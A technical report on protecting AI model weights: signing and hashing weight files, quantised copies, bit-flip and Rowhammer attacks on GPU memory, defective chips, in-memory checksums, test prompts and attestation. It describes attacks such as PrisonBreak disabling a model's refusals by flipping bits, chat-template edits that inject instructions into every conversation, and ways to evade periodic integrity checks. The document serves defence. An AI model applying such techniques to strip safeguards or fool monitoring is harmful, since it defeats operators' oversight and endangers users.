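Testers can use existing code for some attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source Python library that IBM started, includes Knockoff Nets and other extraction attacks on classifiers. *ML-Doctor* (2021) runs model stealing alongside other privacy attacks, but assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and receives its probabilities. For language models that return only text, the code Liu and colleagues published with MEA-Bench fits better, provided the tester adds the missing baselines.

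Public guidance is more useful for planning a test than for judging its result. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists model extraction through an API as a technique, which helps testers describe the threat in standard terms. NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning covers extraction and its defences. OWASP, a software security foundation, had a separate entry for model theft in its 2023 list of the top ten risks for language model applications. The 2025 edition places extraction under "unbounded consumption" and recommends measures such as rate limits and restricted access to log probabilities. The provider still has to choose the budget, the controls and the pass mark.

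## Hashing and signing weight files

To detect changes to weight files, developers hash the files, sign the digests, and check both the digests and the signatures before loading the model. Monitoring queries and altering the model's answers can hinder people who copy a model by querying it, but these defenses don't help against someone who gains access to the weight files and changes them.

### What SHA-256 guarantees

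The usual hash function is SHA-256, which produces a 256-bit digest. It pads the file, splits it into 64-byte blocks and processes them in order, mixing each block with the result from the one before. The last result is the digest. Changing a single bit anywhere in the file gives a digest that looks unrelated to the old one, so a mismatch doesn't show how much changed or where.

An attacker would need more than 2²⁰⁰ attempts by any known method to replace an approved weight file without changing its digest. Finding two files with the same digest is easier when the attacker can choose both, but it still takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts per second. This difficulty protects users from a dishonest publisher who might show reviewers a harmless file and send customers a harmful one with the same digest.

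A digest stored beside the file mainly catches accidents, such as an incomplete download, because an attacker who can replace the weights can usually replace the digest too.

One solution is to keep the expected digest somewhere the attacker can't change it, such as the settings of the system that runs the model. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, calls this digest pinning. But the operator then needs a trustworthy source for the new digest each time the model changes. With a digital signature, the operator needs only the developer's public key, which can stay the same for many versions.

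### From digests to a signed manifest

To sign a model, the developer hashes every file in the release and lists the paths and digests in a manifest. The developer puts the manifest into a standard form so that the same files always give the same bytes, then signs it with a private key and publishes it with the model. Before loading the model, a user checks the signature with the public key, recomputes the digests of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. Any mismatch should stop the model from loading.

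Signing each file separately is weaker than signing one manifest for the whole model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that someone could mix separately signed files that do not belong together, such as new weights and an old configuration. A signed manifest specifies which files belong together. In Red Hat's demonstration, deleting one configuration file from a signed model made verification fail.

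The manifest should cover everything that affects the model's behaviour, not only the weights. A chat template, for example, is a text file that wraps each user's message in markers and instructions before the model receives it. Someone who edits the template can add an instruction to every conversation without changing the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works this way when the developer signs only the weights. Signing the complete release, and checking it when the model runs, prevents the attack.

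### The OpenSSF format

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for model signatures in 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the format works with any type of model file because the signature is a separate file and the model stays unchanged. The signature file has three nested layers.

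| Layer | Contents | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| In-toto statement | The digests and a label for the type of statement | Records what the signer approved |
| DSSE envelope | The statement and the signature on it | Keeps the two together |
| Sigstore bundle | The envelope, a public key or certificate, and any log entry | Supplies what a verifier needs |

The innermost layer follows in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, a general format for claims about software. It has a subject, which identifies the files by their digests, and a predicate, which holds the claim about them. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the documentation for the main signing tool, describes the subject as a list of paths and digests, while ralphbean's *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle* describes it as a single root digest for the whole model. The signature protects every file either way, because changing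 a file would also change the root digest.

DSSE stands for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. The outer layer, the bundle, takes its format from Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software.

To trust a signature, the user has to know in advance which key or identity to expect. The key or certificate in the bundle isn't enough, because an attacker could sign an altered model with a new key and include the matching public key. The signing tool therefore has defaults for signing but none for verification.

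The security of a signature check also depends on where the user gets the key. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the company's certificate from NGC, the online catalogue that also supplies the models. An attacker who controlled the catalogue could replace the certificate, the model and the signature together. A user who had saved the certificate earlier would notice the change.

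### Keys and the public log

Developers can sign with an ordinary private key or with a certificate, a document that links a public key to a name. They can issue the certificate themselves or get one from a company or public authority. The signing tool also supports hardware devices that hold the private key. All these methods require the developer to protect a key for a long time, and anyone who steals it can sign altered models.

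Sigstore's "keyless" method avoids long-lived keys. The developer logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that links the developer's account to a new key. The tool signs the manifest and records the event in a public log. Users can still verify the signature after the certificate expires, because the log entry shows when the signing took place.

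Anyone can add entries to the log, but no one should be able to remove or change them. The verifier requires proof that the signature is in the log, so an attacker who takes over a developer's account cannot produce a signature that the verifier accepts without leaving a public record. A developer who released two models this month but finds three entries under the company's identity knows that something is wrong.

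Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* goes too far in suggesting that monitoring the signature log stops a rogue insider from releasing models in the company's name. The insider can still release a model, and users will accept it until someone notices the log entry and warns them. The log is useful only if the developer checks it. It does not protect developers who sign with an ordinary key, because the tool does not log those signatures.

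### Hash trees

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each, or 140 GB. Hashing the full file with SHA-256 at 2 GB per second takes 70 seconds. If one weight near the start changes, the developer must rehash nearly all of the file, because SHA-256 mixes each block with the result from the previous one.

A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids this. The developer divides the weights into 140 blocks of 1 GB and hashes each one. Hashing the digests in pairs gives 70 new digests, and further rounds give 35, 18, 9, 5, 3, 2 and 1. The last digest is called the root. When a round has an odd number of digests, the developer adds a filler to complete the last pair. The developer then signs the root, which protects all 140 blocks.

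If one block changes, the developer rehashes it, which takes half a second, and then recalculates the eight digests between it and the root. Each of those digests is a hash of only 64 bytes, so this step takes negligible time. Many processors can also hash blocks at once, because no block's hash depends on another's.

The shortcut works only for someone who knows which block changed, such as a developer who has retrained one layer. A user checking for tampering does not know this, so they still have to read all 140 GB. A server that holds only one block can check it against the signed root by using the neighbouring digests at each of the eight levels.

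With 140 blocks, a plain list works almost as well as a tree, since the digests take up less than 5 kilobytes. Smaller blocks make the list much longer. Schrock (2025), in *add shard benchmark experiment*, hashed the 2.2-terabyte Llama 3.1 405B model using various block sizes. Blocks of about 1 MB produced a manifest of roughly 700 MB, while blocks of about 2 GB reduced it to 0.5 MB.

### Measured speeds

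The disk, not the processor, often limits hashing speed. Schrock's test took about 32 minutes with the larger pieces, at about 1.1 GB per second, and only slightly longer with the smaller ones. Schrock attributes the limit to disk speed.

Whether a weight file is hashed during or after the download can matter more than the speed of the hash function. Kliukovkin measured both approaches with SHA-256, using files of random data the size of real models.

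| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download only | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
| Hash during download | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
| Hash after download | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Hashing the larger file during the download added no measurable time, but hashing it afterwards added 53%. The extra pass took nearly 20 minutes, instead of the 70 seconds in the example above, because the file was too large to stay in memory and the disk could read only about 0.13 GB per second. The second pass was much faster for the smaller file, which fitted in memory.

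Graphics processors (GPUs) can hash models faster than CPUs by working on many blocks at once. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that uses a hash tree with 8,192-byte blocks and checks the weights after they reach the GPU's memory. Its fastest version was mostly between 11 and 269 times as fast as a CPU. The gains were smaller for SHA-256 than for the other hash functions because modern CPUs have special instructions for SHA-256. The largest model in these tests had only 1.6 billion weights.

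Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, also argue for hashing on GPUs, and estimate that an ordinary processor can need several minutes to hash 100 GB. But they also estimate that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB each would take 50 to 100 hours, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB. If the second estimate is right, an operator who loads a model once a day has little reason to buy special hardware for hashing, though one who wants to check the weights every few minutes has more reason to.

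### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows that someone with the private key, or with control of the signing account, approved exactly these files, but not that the weights are harmless. A developer who doesn't know that an attacker poisoned the training data will still sign the corrupted model. Google, which helped build the signing tool, therefore makes its guarantee conditional on an uncompromised training system.

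Signing earlier leaves less time for tampering. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, warns that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and publication. It recommends signing as soon as possible after training and describes signing again on publication as useful. If the two sets of digests differ, the developer can investigate before releasing the model.

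A developer can also sign a record of how the model was made, including the training data and software. Google earlier proposed using SLSA, a standard for such records in ordinary software. If someone later finds a fault in a training program, the records would help identify the affected models. Developers can sign test scores in the same way. The signature shows who reported the score, but users still have to decide whether to believe it.

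A valid signature does not show that a weight file is the current version. If a developer signs version 1, discovers a dangerous flaw and releases version 2, an attacker who controls the download site can keep offering version 1 with its genuine signature, and every digest will match. Kliukovkin notes that the attacker could also substitute a different model signed by the same developer. To prevent this, the user's software should require a particular model name and version as well as the right signer. Kliukovkin's design does not yet settle how to ensure that users get the newest version. A developer could help by regularly signing a short notice that names the current version and expires after a few days.

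Users who verify a signed model can detect changes a distributor makes to its files, but the distributor can still withhold an update, or remove the signature and hope that users don't insist on one. CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the danger of a malicious distributor altering a model is therefore easy to misread. CoSAI also suggests that signing helps developers detect unauthorised distribution, but a thief can leave out the separate signature file.

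### Converted and quantised copies

Many people run a quantised copy of a model instead of the files that the developer signed. Quantising stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. At four bits per weight, the 140 GB model shrinks to about 35 GB. Quantising may change every byte of the weight file, so the copy needs a new digest and signature. Further training or conversion to another file format also makes a new digest and signature necessary.

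The person who makes a quantised copy can sign it, but the signature doesn't show that the copy came from the original model. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who adds a hidden backdoor can also validly sign the result. To check the copy, another person has to repeat the conversion from the signed original and get the same digest.

Two untampered conversions of the same weights can give different digests because programs can round at different points in a calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. If it rounds after the multiplication, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it does both operations before rounding, it gets 0.0088. Which method a conversion program uses depends on how it was compiled. A tiny difference can change the scale the program uses for a group of weights, and with it the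 stored values.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 popular collections of quantised models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The files were in GGUF, a format for running models on personal computers. None of the collections recorded enough about the conversion to meet the researchers' standard for an independent check, although 148 had the original weights and other input data available. This is partly because GGUF has no field for details of the software build. Someone who guessed the missing settings could still reproduce at least three of the files.

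In a closer test, the researchers tried to reproduce eight files from four collections. Using only the publisher's description, they reproduced one. When they also matched the rounding behaviour and the number of bits used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on an Intel-type processor and five on an ARM processor. In a separate test of four quantisation types, the two kinds of processor produced identical files when the researchers used a compiler setting that standardises rounding. The setting had no measurable effect on the quality of the one model they checked.

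Some conversions also use calibration data, which indicates how much each weight matters. When Liu and Tsai recalculated this data from the same text, the values typically differed by about 0.005%, but 141 of the model's 335 weight tables changed. Publishers therefore need to release the calibration file itself and include its digest in the manifest.

Accepting near matches would avoid these difficulties but let some tampering through. In the researchers' tests, scattered changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass for harmless rounding differences, and their statistical test missed a targeted change. Even an exact match doesn't prove that a model is safe, because an attacker can design full-precision weights that are harmless until someone quantises them. Quantising them without any tampering will then reproduce the harmful copy exactly.

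### Files that run code

Some model files can run code when a user loads them. The best-known example is pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or install other software without changing any weights. Users therefore need to check the digest and signature before loading such a file, because the code may run before loading finishes.

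A signature on a pickle file identifies who approved the code in it, but not what the code does. Users who don't fully trust the signer should scan the file, open it in an isolated environment or choose a format such as Safetensors, which stores only the weights and descriptive data. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule an organisation might apply in addition to checking signatures. A release in a safer format may still include separate scripts, which need the same caution.

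According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025), Google's model-sharing site Kaggle relies mainly on standard file formats and isolated online workspaces for protection, and does not publicly document any scanning for malicious pickle files. A user who downloads a file to their own computer loses the workspace's protection.

### Adoption and guidance

NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs models in its Granite family through Sigstore, but describes the feature as experimental and warns that it may change. Kaggle has tested automatic signing. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account, and displays the result to visitors. This would help users distinguish a company's real account from an imitation, but it would not reveal tampering before the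 upload.

Fewer systems check signatures on weight files than create them. In July 2026, Kliukovkin wrote that operators running downloaded models still had to arrange verification themselves. Red Hat ships a tool that adds a check before a model starts, but the operator has to select which models it covers. Kliukovkin's proposal to build the check into KServe, a widely used system for running models, was still under review.

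NIST's official standards specify the hash functions and signature algorithms, but not how to apply them to a model. Sharif has submitted a draft on signing both full-precision and quantised weights to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. The draft is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard.

CoSAI's guidance is more practical, though it comes from companies that build and sell AI systems, not from a regulator. It advises developers to sign a model by the time they store it on a sharing site, and to sign every version they retrain, quantise or otherwise change. Sharing sites should check signatures on upload and may reject releases with files missing from the manifest. Users should first decide which signers they trust, then verify the files after downloading them and again just before loading them into memory.

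Kliukovkin adds that the software should refuse to start a model if the signature is missing or the check itself fails. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid the check by deleting the signature. This rule also lets anyone who can damage the stored files stop the service from starting. Kliukovkin accepts that risk because the alternative is to run weights that nobody has verified.

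## Rechecking weights after the model is loaded

A signature check shows that the weight files were intact when the server read them, but the server runs the model from a copy in memory. When loading the weights, the software may convert them to another number format, and it often splits them among several GPUs. After loading, a hardware fault or an intruder can change the weights in memory while the files on disk still match their digests.

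The signed digests can't be compared directly with the copy in memory if conversion or splitting has changed the bytes or their order. The operator then has to load verified files on a trusted machine and compute new digests from the blocks in GPU memory. Other servers can use these new digests only if they convert and split the weights in exactly the same way.

### What a single wrong bit can do

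The effect of a flipped bit depends on its position. In a common 8-bit format, the bits are worth −128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so a weight of 5 is 00000101. Flipping the last bit gives 4, but flipping the first gives −123. In the 16-bit format FP16, changing one particular bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, which turns 0.5 into 32,768.

*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) simulated an attacker who could flip any bit of ResNet-18, an image classifier with 93 million bits of weights. Flipping 13 chosen bits cut its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one point. The attacker needs the weights to work out which bits matter, so a service is more exposed if its model has been published or stolen.

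Language models are vulnerable despite having many more weights. *SBFA* (2025) describes an attack in which one flipped bit made Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models score worse than random guessing on MMLU. The altered weight stayed within the normal range for its layer, so a check for extreme values would have missed it. *TFL* (2026) summarises two attacks that users might not notice. PrisonBreak disables a model's refusals with about 25 bit flips, and SilentStriker makes a model give wrong but fluent answers.

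Random faults are usually much less harmful. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small language model, with random flips in about three of every 10,000 bits. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 ruined its predictions. In some of those 26, just one of the flipped bits was enough to cause the collapse.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rakin and colleagues' simulated attacker could change any bit. Attackers on real hardware have less control, but some can change bits with Rowhammer, an effect in which accessing one row of memory cells very frequently disturbs the charge in nearby rows. The attacker needs to run a program on the same GPU as the model, but does not need permission to write to the model's memory.

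In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) produced the first such flips on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's A6000 workstation GPU. They found only eight flips in the four memory banks they tested, and tried four of those flips on five image classifiers. Two of the four hit the bit that, when flipped, multiplies an FP16 weight by 65,536, and each cut every classifier's accuracy to 0.12% or less. The other two had almost no effect. These figures are the worst of 50 attempts per classifier, each with the flip in a different weight.

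A year later, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, used Rowhammer to corrupt the tables that control which program can use which part of GPU memory, so that their program could read and write all of it. They changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that does the model's matrix calculations, and classifiers' accuracy fell from as much as 80% to 0%. Every weight was still correct, so a check of the weights would not have detected the attack. They also copied a language model's weights out of GPU memory, which monitoring of the weight files would not record.

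*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation GPUs. On the A6000, the count rose from 16 per gigabyte in the GPUHammer tests to more than 114,000. *GPUThor* found no flips on the newer workstation GPUs tested, or on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), such as the A100 and H100. The evidence of danger is therefore strongest for older workstation GPUs that several customers share. But given how fast the count rose on the A6000, the failure to flip bits on other GPUs is weak evidence that they are immune.

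### Chips that miscalculate

A defective chip can produce wrong answers from correct weights without crashing or reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about one in every thousand chips in Google's data centres causes it. Meta (2025) also reports about one such fault per thousand devices. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 GPUs should expect about ten defective ones.

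A typical defective AI chip at Google produced about one wrong output every 45 days of continuous use (916,000 per billion hours of checked operation). In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared 15 servers that had failed a cloud provider's tests with 15 healthy ones. They ran the same training on pairs of servers, using software that made healthy servers produce identical results. Some faulty servers made errors in bursts separated by long periods of correct operation.

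Errors during training can also change the weights. When Ma and colleagues trained models on the faulty servers, the weights gradually drifted from their correct values, although the usual measure of training progress stayed similar. In some fine-tuning runs, the errors ruined the model. As with poisoned training data, a developer who does not notice the corruption will sign the damaged weights as genuine.

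Checking for invalid numbers catches only some of these faults. Meta reports that some errors during training produce "not a number", which spreads through later calculations and can stop work on every machine. Others produce values within the normal range, so the software treats them as correct, and their effects can take weeks or months to notice.

### Which check detects which change

The table assumes that the checks themselves are working and that the attacker has not tampered with them.

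| Change | File digests | Error-correcting memory | Digests of weights in memory | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone alters the file after loading | Yes | No | No | Not until the server reloads it |
| One bit flips in GPU memory | No | Yes, and repairs it | Yes | Only if test answers change |
| A program overwrites weights in memory | No | No | Yes | Only if test answers change |
| A program alters the GPU's library code | No | No | No | Only if test answers change |
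| A chip miscalculates | No | No | No | Only if it fails during the test |

### Monitoring files on disk

File monitoring software recomputes the digests of the weight files on a schedule and can also report every attempt to write to them. It detects replaced or damaged files before more servers load them at the next restart. Each full pass over the 140 GB model takes more than a minute, and much longer on a slow disk. Between passes, an attacker could swap a file, wait for a server to load it and put the original back.

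A verified file system closes this gap by checking data whenever the computer reads it from disk. Linux's fs-verity makes a file read-only and builds a hash tree over it. If a block doesn't match the tree, the read fails. With a 32-byte digest for every 4,096-byte block, the tree takes up a little under 1% of the file's size. An administrator can still replace the whole file with another that has its own valid tree, so the loading software must check that the root digest is the expected one. Neither method checks the copy of the weights in memory after they have been read from disk.

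### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let hardware detect and repair small errors. On the workstation GPUs in these tests, it appears to add one byte for every 16 bytes of data. It can repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two, but with three or more it may "repair" the wrong bit and report nothing.

In the GPUHammer tests, turning ECC on used about 6.5% of the A6000's memory and slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. While preparing GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out such GPUs with ECC off by default.

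ECC would have stopped earlier attacks than GPUThor. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues still caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on an A6000. The GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop its programs after such an error, during which they can use the corrupted data. This was long enough to take full control of the host computer if its IOMMU was off. The IOMMU limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device can reach. A rarer triple bit flip, which ECC failed to report, gave them control even with the IOMMU on.

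NVIDIA updated its advice in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research, NVIDIA recommends using ECC with the IOMMU and says that ECC alone is not a complete defence. It also advises operators to watch for memory errors, unexpected resets and row remapping, in which the GPU retires a faulty row of memory. These signs are useful but incomplete, as Lin and colleagues found that the corrected-error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and that silent triple flips do not trigger remapping.

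ECC can't detect an unauthorised change made through an ordinary write, because the hardware calculates matching check bits for the new value when a program overwrites a weight. It also doesn't catch errors in calculation, which *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) describes as bypassing ECC.

### Checksums over blocks in memory

The operator can detect unauthorised writes by hashing blocks of weights in GPU memory and comparing the results with reference digests. This reveals any change to a block, but the hashing uses computing power and memory bandwidth that the model also needs.

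Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed a cheaper checksum that runs every time the processor fetches weights for a calculation. It adds up a group of 8-bit weights to get a total M, and keeps only two bits:

A = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and B = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

Here ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and "mod 2" gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. Suppose a group's weights are 5, −3, 12 and 7. They total 21, so both bits are 0. If an attacker flips the first bit of the 5, that weight becomes −123 and the total becomes −107. Both bits change to 1, which raises an alarm.

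An attacker who knew the method could also flip the first bit of the −3, turning it into 125. The total would return to 21, and the check would miss the attack. RADAR therefore uses a secret key to decide which weights to subtract instead of add. If the key subtracts the −3, the original total is 27 and the altered one is −229. Bit A then changes from 0 to 1, which reveals the attack. RADAR also builds each group from weights in scattered positions, so the attacker doesn't know which ones share a checksum.

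In simulations with ResNet-18, RADAR caught an average of 9.6 out of 10 bit flips chosen by the attacker. It needed 5.6 KB of protected storage and increased running time by 1.8%. CRC, a standard checksum for detecting accidental errors, needed 36.4 KB and increased running time by almost 10%.

RADAR adds little overhead because it concentrates on the first bit of each weight, where flips do the most damage. In the example, changing the 5 to a 4 would leave both checksum bits the same. Li and colleagues found that an attacker who avoided the first bit needed about 30 flips instead of 10 to do similar damage to a small image classifier. But that result may not hold for language models, where SBFA needed only one flip and kept the weight within its normal range.

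The storage RADAR needs also grows with the model. With the same group size of 512, the checksums for 70 billion weights would take up about 34 MB. That is a lot to keep in the processor's own memory, which is assumed to be out of attackers' reach.

Checking the weights alone would also miss the attack on cuBLAS. The operator can include library code in the list of digests, because it shouldn't change while the model is running. Data that changes constantly, such as the model's intermediate results, still can't be checked this way because it has no fixed digest.

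### Test prompts with known answers

An operator can send the model a fixed set of prompts and compare its answers with saved answers. This tests the whole system, so it can reveal altered library code or a defective chip as well as altered weights. The test adds little load, since a few hundred prompts are a tiny share of a busy service's traffic.

Comparing logits can detect smaller changes than comparing text, because a small change in the logits often leaves the chosen words the same. However, rounding can also change the logits slightly, depending on the hardware, the software and the other requests a server is handling. The operator should either run the test under fixed conditions that give identical results on healthy machines, or allow a small margin of difference, though this could hide a subtle change to the weights.

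A test can detect a change only if the change alters the answer to at least one of its prompts. If an alteration changes the answers to 1% of prompts, 100 randomly chosen prompts have a 37% chance of missing it, and 300 have a 5% chance. If the alteration affects only questions about one drug, even thousands of general prompts may miss it. The operator should keep the test prompts secret, or an attacker could make sure the altered model still answers them correctly.

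Defective chips can also pass tests. Ma and colleagues' cloud provider tests servers with a short training run whose correct results it already knows. All 15 faulty servers had failed the provider's tests, but three made no errors in one of the later experiments. For one type of server at Google, a few days of testing before deployment found 12% of the defective machines, and later testing found another 29%. Monitoring for crashes and other suspicious events found another 49%, and checks built into applications found the last 10%. Test prompts can therefore usefully supplement hardware monitoring but can't replace it.

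### How often to check

Suppose the 140 GB model occupies 140 blocks of memory, each 1 GB, and the operator checks 14 of them each minute. At 2 GB per second, hashing those blocks takes seven seconds. If the operator checks the blocks in rotation, each block is checked every ten minutes, so a lasting change goes unnoticed for at most ten minutes and about five on average. A server that answers 1,000 requests a minute could send 10,000 answers from the altered model before a check detects the change.

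If the operator checks blocks in a fixed rotation, an attacker who knows the order could alter a block just after its check and restore it just before the next one. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks during operation evaded periodic checks. If the operator instead picks 14 blocks at random each minute, the attacker can't predict which ones will be checked. An altered block has a 10% chance of being picked each minute, so the probability that it goes unchecked is 0.9 for one minute and 0.9ⁿ over n minutes.

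| Minutes after a lasting change | Still undetected with rotation | Still undetected with random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 59% |
| 10 | 0% | 35% |
| 22 | 0% | 10% |
| 44 | 0% | Just under 1% |

Rotation is better against random faults, which aren't timed to avoid checks, but random choice is better against an attacker who alters a block and restores it nine minutes later. If well timed, such a change always escapes rotation but has only a 39% chance of escaping random checks. The operator can combine the two methods by shuffling all 140 blocks at the start of each ten-minute round. This checks every block once per round, with no more than 19 minutes between checks of the same block. An attacker who can observe the checks would know that a block, once checked, won't be checked again that round, so the operator should add a few random repeats.

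Hardware tests run much less often because they take machines or computing time away from other work. Meta runs its most thorough tests during maintenance and takes 45 to 60 days to test every machine. Shorter tests, lasting milliseconds to seconds, run alongside ordinary work and cover all the machines within days.

### Protecting the checks

An intruder with full control of a server can change the program that checks the weights so that it always reports success. The operator should therefore keep the reference digests on a separate machine and send the results there. That machine should raise an alarm if a report is missing, or the intruder could switch the checker off. A compromised server can still send the correct digests by replaying earlier ones without reading the weights. To prevent this, the separate machine can send a new random number each time, which the server must hash together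 with the chosen blocks. The separate machine needs its own copy of the weights to calculate the right answer. An intruder can still pass this check by keeping a clean copy of the weights elsewhere on the server and hashing that instead.

The checking program also needs protection when the server starts. With secure boot, each piece of startup software checks the signature on the next before running it, beginning with code that the manufacturer built into the hardware. This prevents an intruder from installing an altered operating system that survives a restart, but not from attacking approved software that is already running.

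Attestation lets a remote verifier check what software a server started. The server's hardware records digests of the software as it loads. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the digests, using a key inside the chip. Including the random number shows that the signed statement is new. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the digests with approved ones. A developer can keep the weights encrypted and release the decryption key only to servers that pass.

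Attestation is a central part of confidential computing, in which hardware also encrypts a program's memory and shields it from the server's administrator. On NVIDIA GPUs, this mode gives each customer entire GPUs. Lin and colleagues say this prevents one customer from using GPUHammer against another, but they did not test other attacks on confidential computing mode.

A standard attestation statement covers the software that loaded but not necessarily the weights, so the software has to hash the weights and add their digest to the statement. The statement describes only the state at the time of measurement. It remains valid even if someone later exploits a flaw in the approved software, so the server has to measure the weights again and produce a new statement.

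People with physical access to the server can defeat attestation. In 2025, researchers published two attacks, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use a small device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50 and worked on DDR4 memory. The TEE.fail device cost less than $1,000 and worked on the newer DDR5. With it, the researchers extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and could forge attestation statements that passed as valid, including ones that undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. Chip makers generally don't promise protection against such attacks. Attestation is therefore good evidence against interference by a remote intruder, but a developer who sends weights to someone else's data centre still has to trust the people who can open the servers.

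### What to do after an alarm

When a check fails, the operator should first move the affected server's traffic to servers that have just passed. If several customers share the machine, the operator should also stop their programs, because one of them may be the cause. Disconnecting the server from the network but leaving it on limits further damage and preserves the contents of its memory.

The operator then saves the altered blocks, error counts, access records and a list of running programs. A restart would erase the weights in memory, and resetting the GPU may permanently replace the faulty row. Saved memory may contain customers' conversations as well as the weights, so the operator has to protect it as carefully as the original files.

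The operator can then load the model from signed files on a different machine and repeat all the checks before returning the model to service. Reloading on the same machine is risky because GPUThor's attackers could take control of the host computer and change the weights again. If an attack is possible, the operator should rebuild the original machine's software and replace any passwords or keys stored on the machine.

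RADAR offers a faster repair for systems that can't wait for a clean copy of the model. It sets every weight in a damaged group to zero. Ten bit flips cut ResNet-18's accuracy from almost 70% to 0.18%, and the repair raised it to about 61%. That might keep a system running until the clean copy arrives, but nobody will have tested the repaired model for safety.

The saved blocks help identify the cause of a change. A single flipped bit on one server suggests a hardware fault, particularly if the same GPU has a history of memory errors. The same change on several servers, or a consistent change to many weights in one block, points to a bad file or a deliberate attack. However, a Rowhammer attack can also flip just one bit, so the operator should check who else was using the GPU before concluding that the hardware is faulty.

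When test answers are wrong but the digests match, the cause may be a defective chip or altered code. Meta isolates faulty machines in training clusters by repeating a short run on smaller and smaller groups until one group reproduces the error. A machine that then behaves normally may still be faulty. Chip makers found no fault in 36% of the suspect chips that Google sent them, partly because they could not recreate the conditions in which the chips had failed.

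Finally, the operator has to review the answers the server sent after its last successful check. A ten-minute rotation may leave 10,000 answers to review, while a hardware test every 45 days could leave millions, most of them probably correct. Rerunning a sample of the saved requests on a healthy server can show how many answers changed and which customers need a warning.

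## Testing which model a remote service is running

A customer who uses a model through an API has no weight files to hash and has to judge from the answers alone.

Many companies run open models such as Llama for customers, and resellers offer access to closed ones such as GPT-5. Either may serve something other than the advertised model. A provider can save money by quantising the weights or by sending some requests to a cheaper model. It can also add hidden instructions to every prompt. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded some customers' requests to Claude.

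Services also go wrong by accident. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept Claude from choosing the most likely tokens, so it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts. The paper also cites tests of companies that run Moonshot's open model Kimi K2. At some of these companies, the model's use of software tools was only 61% to 72% similar to that of a reference version.

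### Comparing answers with the published weights

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the problem as a statistical test. The tester sends each prompt in a set to the service several times, then does the same with the published weights on a trusted machine. Since a model rarely gives the same answer twice, the test compares the two groups of answers rather than individual answers.

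The test measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token. "The cat sat down" and "The dog sat there" match in two positions out of four. It uses these similarities to calculate maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the statistic that some providers' detectors use to compare batches of queries. To set the threshold, the researchers compared two groups of answers from the reference weights 1,000 times and found the value that only 5% of these comparisons exceeded.

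The main experiment used quantised or watermarked versions of five open models, with 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles as prompts. With ten answers per prompt, the median detection rate, or statistical power, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It detected every replacement of one model by another, except within the Llama family. If a provider had replaced Llama 3.1 70B with the far cheaper 8B version, the test would have missed the change a quarter of the time.

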